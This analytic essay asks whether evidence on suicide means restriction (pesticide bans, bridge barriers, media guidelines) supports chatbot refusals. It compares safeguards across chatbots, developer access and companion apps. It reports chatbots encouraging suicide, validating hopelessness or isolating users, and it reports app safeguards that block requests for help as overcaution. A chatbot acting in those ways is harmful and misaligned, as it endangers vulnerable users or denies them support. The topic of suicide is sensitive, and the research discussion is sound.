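Researchers can also test for switching when a new method becomes popular. If people simply choose among the available methods, the new one should replace older ones without raising total suicides. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examined three periods in which a new form of gas poisoning spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Total suicides rose by between 23% and 71% in five of the six groups studied.

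Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, gas suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while suicides by other methods fell by only 0.9, so most of the increase seems to have been additional deaths rather than switches from other methods. The Taiwanese results are less clear, because suicides there were already increasing before the new method appeared. Total suicides fell by 46% among women in England and Wales between 1975 and 1992, but very few of them used the new method, so it could hardly have affected the total.

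### Pesticide bans and Sri Lanka

Pesticide bans provide some of the best evidence, because in parts of Asia pesticides have accounted for a large share of suicides. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine Asian studies published since 2017. Pesticide suicides fell in all nine, and by 28% to 61% in the six that allowed for earlier trends. Only five studies reported total suicides, which fell in four of them. In the three that allowed for earlier trends, total suicides fell by 7% to 45%.

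The 45% fall in suicides comes from China, and pesticide bans can't explain all of it. In the poorer countries in the review, pesticides accounted for at most 51% of suicides, so even a 61% fall in pesticide deaths would lower the total by no more than about 31%. The rest must have another cause, such as economic growth or the move to cities.

Taiwan's 7% is easier to believe. Pesticides accounted for about 12% of suicides there, so the 44% fall in pesticide deaths should have reduced the total by about 5%. An effect that small is easy to miss, and an earlier study of the same ban, with one less year of data, found no change in the total.

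The Indian state of Kerala was an exception. Pesticide suicides there fell by 48% after regional bans, but total suicides rose by 3%. Rubbo and colleagues judged only one of the nine studies to have a low risk of bias in every respect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The strongest national example is Sri Lanka, which had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the mid-1990s. The government banned a series of highly toxic pesticides, starting in 1984. Using police records, Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014) found in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* that deaths by self-poisoning peaked at 42 per 100,000 in 1994–96, when they made up 79% of all suicides. By 2010–12 they had fallen to 11 per 100,000 and made up 48% of suicides.

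These shares imply that the total suicide rate fell from about 53 to about 23 per 100,000, nearly as much as the rate of poisoning deaths fell. Deaths by one other method rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 by 2010–12, but this rise was small compared with the fall in poisoning deaths.

The bans were probably not the only cause. Suicide rates among people aged 17 to 25 began to fall in the early 1980s, around or before the first ban. But rates in every age group fell after the government banned the last pesticides in the most toxic class in 1995. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war did not explain the decline.

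A second round of bans shows the same thing over a shorter period. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell by 4.3 per 100,000 and all suicides by 4.0. The economy and the population had very little time to change, and Rubbo and colleagues note that the analysis allowed for earlier trends. This is one of the clearest cases showing that a restriction can lower the overall suicide rate.

### South Korea's twelve years

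South Korea is a harder test because its raw figures seem to show that people switched entirely to other methods. The government restricted sales of a highly toxic pesticide in November 2011 and banned it in October 2012, along with several others at about the same time. Suicide prevention was not the main aim.

*Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used national death records from 2004 to 2023. Pesticide suicides averaged 244 a month before the restrictions and 81 afterwards. But suicides by all methods averaged 1,120 a month before and 1,121 afterwards, because suicides by other methods rose by about as much as pesticide suicides fell.

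To estimate the effect of the ban, Kim and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which asks whether a trend changed when a policy began. In simplified form, their model was:

√*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(time) + *β*₂(jump) + *β*₃(early trend) + *β*₄(later trend) + *N*

*Y* is the number of pesticide suicides in a month. The first two terms describe the trend before the restriction. The next three allow for a sudden change when the restriction began, a change of trend in the first 36 months, and another change of trend after that. *N* accounts for seasonal patterns and similarity between neighbouring months.

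In the model, pesticide suicides declined much more steeply in the first three years, with no sudden jump, which would fit people gradually using up the pesticide they already had. Setting the three policy terms to zero extends the old trend to estimate how many deaths there would have been without the ban. By that comparison, the ban averted 10,846 pesticide deaths, a reduction of 48%. The crude fall was 67%, but that includes the decline already under way before the ban.

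The estimate of 10,846 deaths averted is very uncertain. When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times on resampled blocks of months, the 95% interval ran from 29,715 deaths averted to 567 extra deaths, which includes zero. They got a similar estimate of 11,473, with an interval from 793 to 26,700, when they fitted the model only to the years before the ban. They also cite a separate analysis that estimated 8,353. A substantial benefit is still the most likely explanation. However, the estimate covers only pesticide deaths, so it would overstate the lives saved if some people switched to other methods.

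Kim and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that few people switched methods. First, most of the increase in other methods was in gas poisoning, which began to rise in August 2008, more than three years before the restrictions. Second, people aged 65 or over accounted for 55% of pesticide suicides but only 7% of gas suicides. Third, total suicides began to decline relative to their earlier trend after the ban.

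The fact that gas suicides began rising before the ban doesn't show that the ban added nothing to the rise. Gas poisoning caused 3,300 deaths in the whole period before the restrictions. Even if all of them had happened after August 2008, that would be about 83 a month, compared with about 162 a month after the restrictions, so gas suicides kept rising. However, the separate analysis found that the rise did not intensify after the ban, which is some evidence that the ban didn't add to it.

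The ages of those who died are a better argument against a switch to gas. Only 1,824 people aged 65 or over died by gas poisoning in the 20 years, so most of the thousands of older people who no longer died by pesticides cannot have switched to gas. They could have switched to another method, though, and Kim and colleagues did not test the timing of other methods in the same way.

The matching monthly averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because each covers many years and South Korea's suicide rate was unusually high just before the ban, after the 2008 financial crisis. In figures gathered by Lim and colleagues, total suicides fell from 34.9 to 30.3 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2013, when the restrictions took hold. But the country also passed a suicide prevention law in 2011, which may explain some of the fall. South Korea therefore provides good evidence on pesticide deaths, reasonable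 evidence against wholesale switching to other methods, and weak evidence on the number of lives saved.

### Barriers and nearby sites

People may also use the same method somewhere else. This displacement is easiest to study at bridges and cliffs, where a barrier blocks one site but not others.

Steeg and colleagues summarise a review, led by Jane Pirkis, of eight barriers and similar structures. Before the structures went up, 436 people had died at the sites, or 5.7 a year. Afterwards 21 died, or 0.5 a year. After weighting the studies, Pirkis and colleagues estimated the reduction at 86%. Deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%.

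The 44% rise in deaths at nearby sites can't be subtracted from the percentage fall at the protected sites, because the two are percentages of different numbers. Lim and colleagues report that the same review found a 28% overall fall in deaths by jumping. These three percentages are consistent only if the nearby sites originally had about four-fifths as many deaths as the protected ones. If the protected sites had 5.7 deaths a year, the nearby sites had about 4.6. In that case, the barriers prevented about 4.9 deaths a year at the protected sites, while deaths nearby rose by about 2.0.

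On this rough estimate, about two in every five deaths prevented at a barrier were offset by additional deaths nearby. The true share could be lower, because some of the rise nearby might have happened anyway. It could also be higher if some people died further away or by another method, which these figures don't cover.

A review by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence combined seven studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicides at other sites. But its best estimate was a 46% rise, almost the same as in the earlier review. The plausible range ran from a 16% fall to a 154% rise, so the studies were too small to show whether suicides at other sites rose or fell. Some suicides probably do move to other sites, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

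### Why partial switching still saves lives

Defenders of safer defaults hope that restricting a method will delay an attempt until the crisis has passed. A restriction can also save people who switch methods, by leading them to one they are more likely to survive.

There is good evidence that suicidal feelings can change within hours. In 2017 Evan Kleiman and colleagues asked two groups of high-risk adults to rate their suicidal thoughts several times a day. More than a quarter of the ratings differed substantially from the previous one, made a few hours earlier, and nearly all participants had at least one large change. Participants rated their thoughts at the time, so the results did not depend on memory.

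Some people also act soon after deciding to. In 2009 Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients who had recently attempted suicide. Nearly half said they started the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of it. These accounts come only from survivors, who may misremember, and someone who decides quickly may still have been unhappy for years. The most dangerous period passes, but the distress that led to it may return.

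The best evidence that blocking a suicide attempt can prevent a death comes from following people who were stopped. In 1978 Richard Seiden traced 515 people who were stopped from jumping off an American bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, far more than we would expect if most people switched methods. These people may have been less determined than those who died, and someone had intervened in person, which a barrier doesn't do.

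Studies of hospital patients give similar results. In 2014 Robert Carroll, Chris Metcalfe and David Gunnell combined studies of people treated for self-harm and found that about 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. Rubbo and colleagues say that fewer than 5% of people who harm themselves later die by suicide, and that the share is even lower in poorer countries. Some of these people never intended to die, so the risk after a serious attempt is probably higher. That risk is also many times higher than the general population's, which is why survivors need care.

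More people can survive suicide attempts even if attempts do not become less common. In Sri Lanka, Knipe and colleagues found that hospital admissions for poisoning rose between 2004 and 2010, while the share of pesticide patients who died in hospital roughly halved. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports that in Samoa, deaths rose and fell with the availability of a toxic pesticide, but attempts did not. Restrictions there seem to have saved lives without reducing attempts.

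Suppose 100 people would have died by a method that is no longer available. If 60 of them switch to another method and half of those survive, 30 die. If a tenth of the 70 survivors later die by suicide, the total rises to 37. The restriction has still saved 63 people, although most of the original 100 switched. If every alternative were as deadly as the original method, it would have saved 36.

### What makes switching more likely

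Some people do switch methods when one is restricted, but this usually offsets only part of the fall in deaths, and how much depends on the method and the place. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* (Lin and Lu, 2011) lists six studies from Western countries that found switching in particular groups, mostly men or young people. People who switched tended to choose a similar method, such as one form of poisoning instead of another.

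In Taiwan, Lin and Lu found almost no switching. Between 1983 and 1993, poisoning suicides (mainly from pesticides) fell from 12.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 among men and from 10.0 to 2.6 among women. Suicides by the other main method also fell slightly, while those by less common methods rose slightly among men aged 25 to 44. People leaving farming may have contributed as much to the fall in poisonings as restrictions did.

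Lin and Lu explain why people did not switch using three factors from the British gas research: how easy an alternative is to get, how acceptable it seems, and how popular it already is. Medicines and household gas were easy to get in Taiwan and carried no particular stigma. But few people there had used them for suicide, so they may not have come to mind. By the 2000s, newer methods had spread and suicides were rising again. A restriction may therefore work less well once the alternatives become familiar.

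The restriction also has to be thorough. Pesticide bans have reduced deaths more reliably than rules that only require buyers to hold a licence. Safer household gas reached every home on the network, whereas rules on car emissions applied only to new cars. In Australia and Japan, deaths from car exhaust rose after the rules took effect, and car ownership was also growing in Japan.

Finally, the restricted method has to be common enough to affect the total number of suicides. Household gas accounted for only about 6% of American suicides in 1950. When this method nearly disappeared, the overall rate could not have fallen much even if nobody had switched to another method, and it showed little visible change.

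## Does the finding carry over from objects to information and conversation?

A barrier on a bridge makes a lethal method physically harder to reach. When a chatbot refuses to describe a method, the user loses one source of information but has the same physical access as before. The results for gas and pesticides are therefore only indirect evidence about refusals.

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* concludes that restricting a method may work particularly well when it is popular, highly lethal, widely available and hard to replace with a similar one. The argument also depends on many crises being short enough for a delay to outlast them. A chatbot's refusal meets some of these conditions much better than others.

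### Where a refusal differs from a barrier

Safer household gas could reduce British suicides substantially because gas was used in so many of them. The effect of safer chatbots would depend on the share of suicides that relied on something a chatbot told the person. Nobody has measured that share, but it is probably far smaller than the share that involved gas, because many people who die by suicide never look for instructions.

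Suppose a share *a* of the people who die by suicide first asked a chatbot about methods and got an answer, and a share *k* of them would have survived without such an answer. If a share *e* of this second group would have found an equivalent answer elsewhere, refusals would prevent a fraction *ak*(1 − *e*) of all suicides. As a guess, setting *a* at 5%, *k* at 20% and *e* at 50% gives 0.5%, or about 240 of the roughly 48,000 suicides in the United States each year. Preventing that many deaths would be well worth a safeguard that imposes little burden, but the effect would be very hard to see in national statistics.

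The value of *e* matters a lot, and here a refusal compares badly with a barrier. A barrier still works on people who know all about the bridge, but a refusal can't remove what a user has already learned. A user who hasn't learned it can try websites, books or another chatbot.

But those sources may not be equal substitutes for a chatbot. A web page shows everyone the same text, while a chatbot answers follow-up questions, adapts to the user's circumstances and may sound like someone who knows them. If that makes its information more dangerous, a search engine doesn't fully replace what a refusal withholds.

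The condition about lethality may partly carry over to information. Means restriction saves some people because they switch to a method they are more likely to survive. Similarly, someone who attempts suicide without technical details may be more likely to survive than someone who has them. This is a reason to withhold details even from a user who seems to have settled on a method, though the effect is untested for chatbots.

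The comparison with objects is weakest on delay. People who attempt suicide within minutes of first thinking of it probably don't stop to consult a chatbot, and people who do consult one can quickly look elsewhere.

*Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, a large online survey, supports this. When people made an attempt, physical access to a method became especially important, and they were more likely to act on impulse. When they were only thinking about suicide, which methods came to mind mattered more, and these were often not the ones they later used. A refusal therefore probably has most of its effect at the earlier stage, when someone is thinking or planning.

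### When a method comes to mind

Florentine and Crane (2010), in *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, use "cognitive availability" to mean how readily suicide or a particular method comes to mind. They argue that the media can increase it through technical information and sensational or inaccurate portrayals. They think limiting it can prevent suicides, provided that people are unlikely to switch to another method and that other kinds of prevention continue.

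If they are right, a refusal can save a life without delaying anybody, because the user never starts thinking about that method. The refusal is then most like an editor's decision to leave the method out of a news story.

The best test of this idea comes from East Asia. In 1998 the media in Hong Kong widely reported a suicide by a method that hardly anyone there had used. The materials were already on sale there and in Western countries, where, as *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* points out, very few people died this way. The main change in Hong Kong was in what people knew about the method and how they saw it.

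Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) tracked the spread of this method in official death records. In Hong Kong, its share of suicides rose from 0.1% in 1997 to 26% in 2003. In Taiwan, it rose from under 1% in the mid-1990s to 31% in 2006.

Chang and colleagues tested whether these were additional deaths by fitting straight lines to the yearly suicide rates and looking for years when the slope changed. Suicides by other methods in Hong Kong fell by 0.27 per 100,000 a year from 1995 to 2011, and the slope did not change when the new method arrived. If many people had switched to it from other methods, the fall should have become steeper. The total rate rose by 0.63 per 100,000 a year until 2003.

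This suggests that most people who died by the new method in Hong Kong would not otherwise have died by suicide. But Hong Kong's economy was weak for much of this period, which could have pushed up suicides by other methods, and some people switching to the new method might have hidden that rise.

In Japan, by contrast, the figures show no sign that the new method raised the total suicide rate. Deaths in the category that includes the method more than doubled, from 1,556 in 2002 to 3,662 in 2003, but the total rate stayed almost flat from 1998 to 2011. Deaths by other methods were falling by 0.24 per 100,000 a year. That fall had begun several years before the jump, so it doesn't prove that people switched methods.

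Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) compared newspaper coverage of the new method in Taiwan with the number of deaths each day. They found 334 articles about the method in two of the three main papers between 1998 and 2002. Each additional article was associated with 16% more deaths by that method the next day, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. Articles about other methods had no such link with deaths by those methods.

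The deaths also led to more reporting, since each death by the new method was followed by 31% more articles about it. But reporting peaked in February 2002, four months before the deaths did, which is some evidence that the articles contributed to them.

After newspaper coverage declined, deaths by the new method stayed high. Chen and colleagues conclude that people may keep using a method without further coverage once it is well known. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) also summarises earlier research suggesting that news reports increase suicides by new methods but not by established ones, unless a celebrity used them. A chatbot's refusal therefore probably does the most good when few people have heard of the method.

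A new suicide method may also be used by people who would not have used an existing one. *Suicide Methods in Asia* argues that the people who died by this new method differed from those who used other methods, so some of them might not otherwise have died by suicide.

But knowing more about a method doesn't always make people more likely to use it. *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide* reports interviews with 20 British adults who had lost someone to suicide. Some felt that suicide had become an acceptable option, while others felt deterred from it. All those who talked about methods felt deterred from the one used by the person they had lost. They knew from experience what the death had been like for everyone else, which a set of instructions doesn't include.

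### A book that changed the method but not the total

The most direct evidence on instructions comes from a 1991 American bestseller that described ways for people with terminal illnesses to end their lives. Marzuk and colleagues (1993) examined suicides in New York City in the year after its publication. Deaths by one of the methods in the book rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

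A national follow-up in the American Journal of Psychiatry found that from 1990 to 1991, deaths by one of the book's methods rose by 31%, from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other rose by 5%, from 3,143 to 3,314. The total number of suicides did not change.

A sceptic about refusals can fairly call this substitution, because the instructions seem to have changed the method people used but not the number who died. If so, withholding the instructions would not have saved anyone.

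But the study could not really distinguish additional deaths from switches. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, less than 1% of the roughly 30,000 suicides in the United States that year, and the total can vary by that much from year to year for unrelated reasons. All 274 could have been additional deaths, or none. The book's intended readers were also seriously ill people who may have thought about dying for a long time. A teenager in a sudden crisis might respond to the same information very differently.

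### What happens when newspapers hold back

Studies of news reports have more data. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared suicides before and after media reports, over periods of up to two months. Total suicides rose by 13% (plausible range 8% to 18%) after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

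The rise in total suicides means the reports did more than redirect people from one method to another. However, information about methods can't easily explain the whole rise. A 30% rise in suicides by one method would raise the total by 13% only if that method already accounted for about 43% of suicides. If the celebrities' methods were less common than that, some of the additional deaths were by other methods, perhaps because people grieved for the celebrity or identified with them. This is only a rough check, because the two percentages come from different sets of studies.

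For suicide reporting in general, an additional article had no detectable effect on the number of deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues had expected mixed results, since some articles may do harm and others may protect people. They also found signs of publication bias, so the celebrity effects may be somewhat smaller than estimated.

Editors have tried limiting what they report about suicide. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and asked the media to stop or minimise their reporting of suicides on the Vienna subway. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts there fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second half, and stayed low in the following years. Another analysis found a 75% fall, sustained for five years.

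These numbers are small and had been climbing since 1984, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal, though that is less likely to explain why they stayed low for so long. The second analysis also found no significant link between clusters of suicides and media reports, which counts against the theory that the reports had caused the clusters. Figures for the subway alone can't show whether people died elsewhere instead.

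Later guidelines have changed what journalists write. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, combined 15 studies from 11 countries and found that reports were 33% more likely to leave out the suicide method after guidelines came in.

Whether this saved lives is much less certain. Only three of the studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their combined estimate was a 3% fall in suicides, with a plausible range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The Austrian guidelines had the largest apparent effect, particularly in regions where the media cooperated closely. In parts of Canada, some journalists opposed the guidelines.

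A newspaper also describes a method to many thousands of people who didn't ask about it, whereas a chatbot usually describes one to a single person who did ask and who already has suicide in mind. The media evidence therefore strongly supports a rule that chatbots should never bring up a method unprompted, and gives weaker support to a rule that they should refuse when asked.

### Forums and search engines

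Suicide forums are closer to chatbots in this respect, because people go looking for them. In April 2025 Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into one such forum under the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users in the UK from illegal content. Campaigners have linked the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK.

The forum began blocking visitors from the UK in July 2025, but Ofcom found that the block was not fully effective. In May 2026, Ofcom fined the forum's US-based provider £950,000. The provider then closed one of the remaining gaps in the block.

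That July, Ofcom announced in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) that it had no legal options left. The block now kept out the vast majority of UK users. The Act does not let Ofcom regulate what the forum shows to the rest of the world, or ask a court to make internet providers block a site that is no longer breaking the rules. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* that campaigners condemned the decision.

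The provider had not paid its fine by then. In October, Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee that only two of the 11 providers fined under the Act had paid. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek court orders when a provider doesn't pay, and in advance in case a site drops its block.

Ofcom took 15 months to close most of one source of information in one country, and the announcement includes no estimate of how many deaths this will prevent. This is a reason not to assume that information will stay scarce when one source disappears. Large chatbot companies should be easier to regulate, because they have assets that a court can seize and a business to protect. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay.

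After the investigation, major search engines removed their links to the forum. Search services in the UK must also demote or block harmful results and display crisis information, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom updates guidance on protecting people from online suicide and self harm*. Demoting a result makes it harder to find, a little like a barrier. A help panel leaves the results in place and adds a phone number, much like the banner on a chatbot. Search engines have shown such panels for years, but there appears to be no good evidence on whether they reduce suicide or self-harm.

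### Encouragement and comfort

Unlike a bridge, a chatbot can agree with someone that their life is hopeless or persuade them to phone a friend. Research on physical means therefore provides very little evidence about a large part of what chatbots do.

Rules against encouragement are more like the rules we apply to people's conduct. The Ofcom case was about content that intentionally encourages or assists suicide, which is a criminal offence in the UK. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. But American law on this varies. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it violated free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it.

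Criminal law depends heavily on intent, and it is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to intend a death. A company can write a default without settling this. A crisis line would dismiss a counsellor who urged a caller towards suicide, and a company can train its chatbot never to urge a user towards suicide for the same reason, without first estimating how many lives the rule will save.

A rule on conduct also avoids much of the problem of substitution. Someone who is refused information may look for it elsewhere, but most people don't go looking for encouragement (though some users of suicide forums may). In several of the families' accounts, the encouragement built up gradually in conversations that had begun with something else. A user who never asked for encouragement has no particular reason to seek a replacement when the chatbot stops giving it.

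The evidence that encouragement does harm is indirect, because no researcher could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages them. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues linked recent suicidal thoughts to harmful replies, but it could not show which came first. The media research suggests that both the technical details and the way people talk about suicide matter, so guidelines warn against romanticising it or presenting it as a solution to problems.

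This would be weak support for a safeguard that greatly restricted users. But a ban on encouragement restricts them very little, since almost nobody has a good reason to want a chatbot to urge them to die. A novelist can still get help with a cruel character's dialogue.

A rule about validation is harder to write, because taking someone's pain seriously can turn into agreeing that nothing will ever improve. Isolation is easier to define, at least when a chatbot advises a user not to tell anyone. The same survey also gives modest support for suggesting that the user talk to a friend or relative.

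A barrier also can't provide comfort. Scotti Requena and colleagues describe research in which stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis reduced suicidal thinking. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide. A song by the rapper Logic, named after an American crisis line's number, substantially increased calls to that line.

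Even very brief contact may help. In a trial that Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom published in 2001, some patients who had refused further treatment after a hospital stay received short letters expressing concern. In the first two years, fewer of them died by suicide than similar patients who received no letters. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results. The letters came from a person who had met the patient, so kind messages from a chatbot might not have the same effect.

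If comfort does protect people, ending the conversation removes a source of protection. A barrier on a bridge doesn't keep a passer-by from stopping to talk. The research on means restriction therefore supports withholding information about methods, but it gives no reason to end the conversation.

### Which defaults the comparison supports

A chatbot can also help restrict access to physical means of self-harm. When users mention suicidal thoughts, it could encourage them to ask someone they trust to help make their home safer, as clinicians already do with some patients. The chatbot wouldn't need to estimate the user's risk beyond what they had said. This approach is the closest to the evidence on physical means, but it works only if the user acts on the advice.

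The table sorts this and the other main defaults by how much support they get from the comparison with means restriction, including the evidence on cognitive availability. A default with no support from the comparison may still be a good idea, but it needs a separate justification.

| Default | Support from the comparison | Reason | Other grounds for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging users to get help making their home safer | Strong | It restricts physical access, if the user acts on it | Clinicians' practice |
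| Never bringing up a method that the user has not mentioned | Strong | It keeps a method from coming to mind, as news guidelines try to do | It costs other users almost nothing |
| Withholding details of little-known methods | Strong | Knowledge is the scarce part, and there are fewer other sources | The spread of a new method in Hong Kong and Taiwan |
| Withholding details of well-known methods | Weak | Most users can find the information elsewhere | Less detail may make an attempt easier to survive |
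| Pauses late at night or in high-risk conversations | Weak | They delay the conversation but not access to a method | They may limit dependence, but may also cut off comfort |
| Never encouraging suicide or secrecy | None | Encouragement is conduct, not a means | Law and ethics, media research and users' reports of harm |
| Less flattery and limits on companionship | None | The harm builds up over weeks and has no physical counterpart | Rose's argument for removing a harmful exposure |
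| Crisis lines and suggestions to contact someone | None | They add help and restrict nothing | Some survey evidence, mainly for suggesting a friend or relative |
| Hard stops | None | A company can withhold methods without ending the conversation | Fear that the chatbot will reply badly |

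## Where users go when one chatbot restricts

A user restricted by one chatbot can open another within a minute. Whether the restriction still helps depends on how many users switch and how the other chatbot responds to them.

Suppose the users whom a restriction affects each suffer an average harm of *h*₀ on the original chatbot. A share *d* of them move to a substitute, where the average harm is *h*₁, and the others suffer no further harm. The average harm goes from *h*₀ to *d* × *h*₁, so the restriction helps when:

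*d* × *h*₁ < *h*₀

For example, suppose 1,000 users each get two harmful replies a month, or 2,000 in total. If a restriction leads 30% of them to move to a substitute that gives them four each, and the rest get none, the total falls to 1,200 and the restriction helps. If 60% move, the total rises to 2,400 and the restriction backfires. If the substitute is no worse than the original, the restriction can't backfire in this way even if everybody moves.

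The condition leaves out people who stop using chatbots and are worse off without them. In the example where 30% move, 700 people do not. If losing the chatbot is as bad for each of them as one harmful reply a month, the total is 1,900 and the benefit nearly disappears.

### How harmful the substitutes are

Users can move to a rival general-purpose chatbot or a companion app. They may also use a product another firm built on the same model without the consumer safeguards, or a model they download.

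*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots in 960 simulated conversations. In each, one AI model played a person with suicidal thoughts or plans for 20 turns, and another counted the chatbot's harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or taking the place of human contact.

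The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. The general chatbots differed even more from each other. xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4.

If we treat these counts as a measure of harm, restricting an average general chatbot would do more harm than good once more than a third of the affected users moved to companion apps. For Claude Sonnet 5, the threshold would be about 9%. So the safer a chatbot already is, the more easily a new restriction can do harm by driving people away. Restricting a companion app is less risky, because a user who moves to an average general chatbot would encounter only a third as many harmful behaviours.

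These limits are rough, because a count of bad replies doesn't measure how much they hurt anyone. One of the test's three Character.AI characters was a bully, which may have raised the companion apps' average. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not the AI judge's individual decisions.

The risk from a substitute chatbot also depends on how old its model is. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with suicide-related writing when the user's distress should have been apparent. A small app that uses an old model to save money may therefore be more dangerous than the chatbot the user left.

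Habit may keep some people from leaving a chatbot that adds restrictions. According to Apptopia (2026), a company that sells data on app use, 86% of Americans who regularly used a chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026 used only one. So most people who left would have to get used to a new product, though they could do so quickly.

### The same model with and without the app

Many apps, games and educational tools run on models from the large AI companies. The developers of these products connect to the model directly, through an application programming interface (API). The AI company's own app may add filters, standing instructions and crisis messages that developers don't get through the API.

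In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these additions matter. They used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by how risky they were to answer. In March 2026 they put each question to each of five models 100 times through the public app and 100 times through developer access, which produced 30,000 responses. They used an AI classifier to label whether each response answered the question directly. Its labels matched those of human coders on 96% of a sample of 300 responses.

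The models answered directly 77.4% of the time through developer access and 62.2% of the time through the apps. They answered nearly all the low-risk questions, such as requests for national statistics, by either route. On high-risk questions, the rates were 80.1% through developer access and 48.4% through the apps. On very-high-risk questions, they were 24.8% and 4.6%.

The safeguard is therefore partly in the model and partly in the app. Without the app, the models declined to answer about three-quarters of the very-high-risk questions. The apps cut the remaining direct answers by about four-fifths.

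Companies differ in how much they rely on the model or the app for safeguards. When asked very-high-risk questions through developer access, ChatGPT's model gave one direct answer in 600 attempts, compared with 35 in the app, so its protection came almost entirely from the model. Another model answered nearly half of these attempts through developer access and none in its app. Someone who moved from that app to an unprotected product built on the same model would lose most of the safeguards without knowing it.

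*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a second comparison, also found that the gap depends on the model. ChatGPT's app referred users to help 40 times as often as developer access did when both ran GPT-4o. With GPT-5, the overall differences in behaviour were much smaller, and the app did slightly worse.

When someone asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, however, a direct answer usually contains useful suggestions. Cantor and colleagues found that models answered such questions directly 91.2% of the time through developer access but only 72.4% through the apps. Grok's app gave no direct answer in 200 attempts at two of these questions, although the same model gave one every time through developer access. Some of the apps' safeguards seem to block help along with dangerous information.

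These results probably exaggerate the danger of the typical product built on a large company's model. Cantor and colleagues tested developer access without additional instructions, and they expect apps with their own instructions to fall between the two routes. They also tested single questions, not conversations, and the companies have since released newer models.

Downloadable models come without a company app, and whoever runs one can change how it behaves. They can also be too distant. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one of them, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk. Someone who left a chatbot because it shut them out could be shut out again.

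### What happened after Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI's ban on open-ended conversations between under-18s and its characters is the closest thing to a real test of whether users switch chatbots when one restricts them. The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025. It took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, though teenagers kept access to some other features.

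Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. Some teenagers may have stayed because the company mistook them for adults. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who was worried about those who left, called in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* for a more gradual withdrawal and for the company to connect distressed children with clinicians.

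Some of the barred teenagers looked for replacements. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, where small developers advertised to them. One developer said it would be stupid not to profit from the people leaving Character.AI, and estimated that the new site's core users were about 16 to 25 years old. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by Character.AI users, also covers posts about moving to other platforms and the tools users built to help each other move.

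Nobody has published what share of the barred teenagers moved to other sites. One site in the Bureau's report had nearly 400 users and another had 100,000, but the larger one collected no data on age. Together they had about 0.5% as many users as Character.AI, which had more than 20 million a month in 2024. There are dozens of similar sites, though, and the barred teenagers were only part of Character.AI's users.

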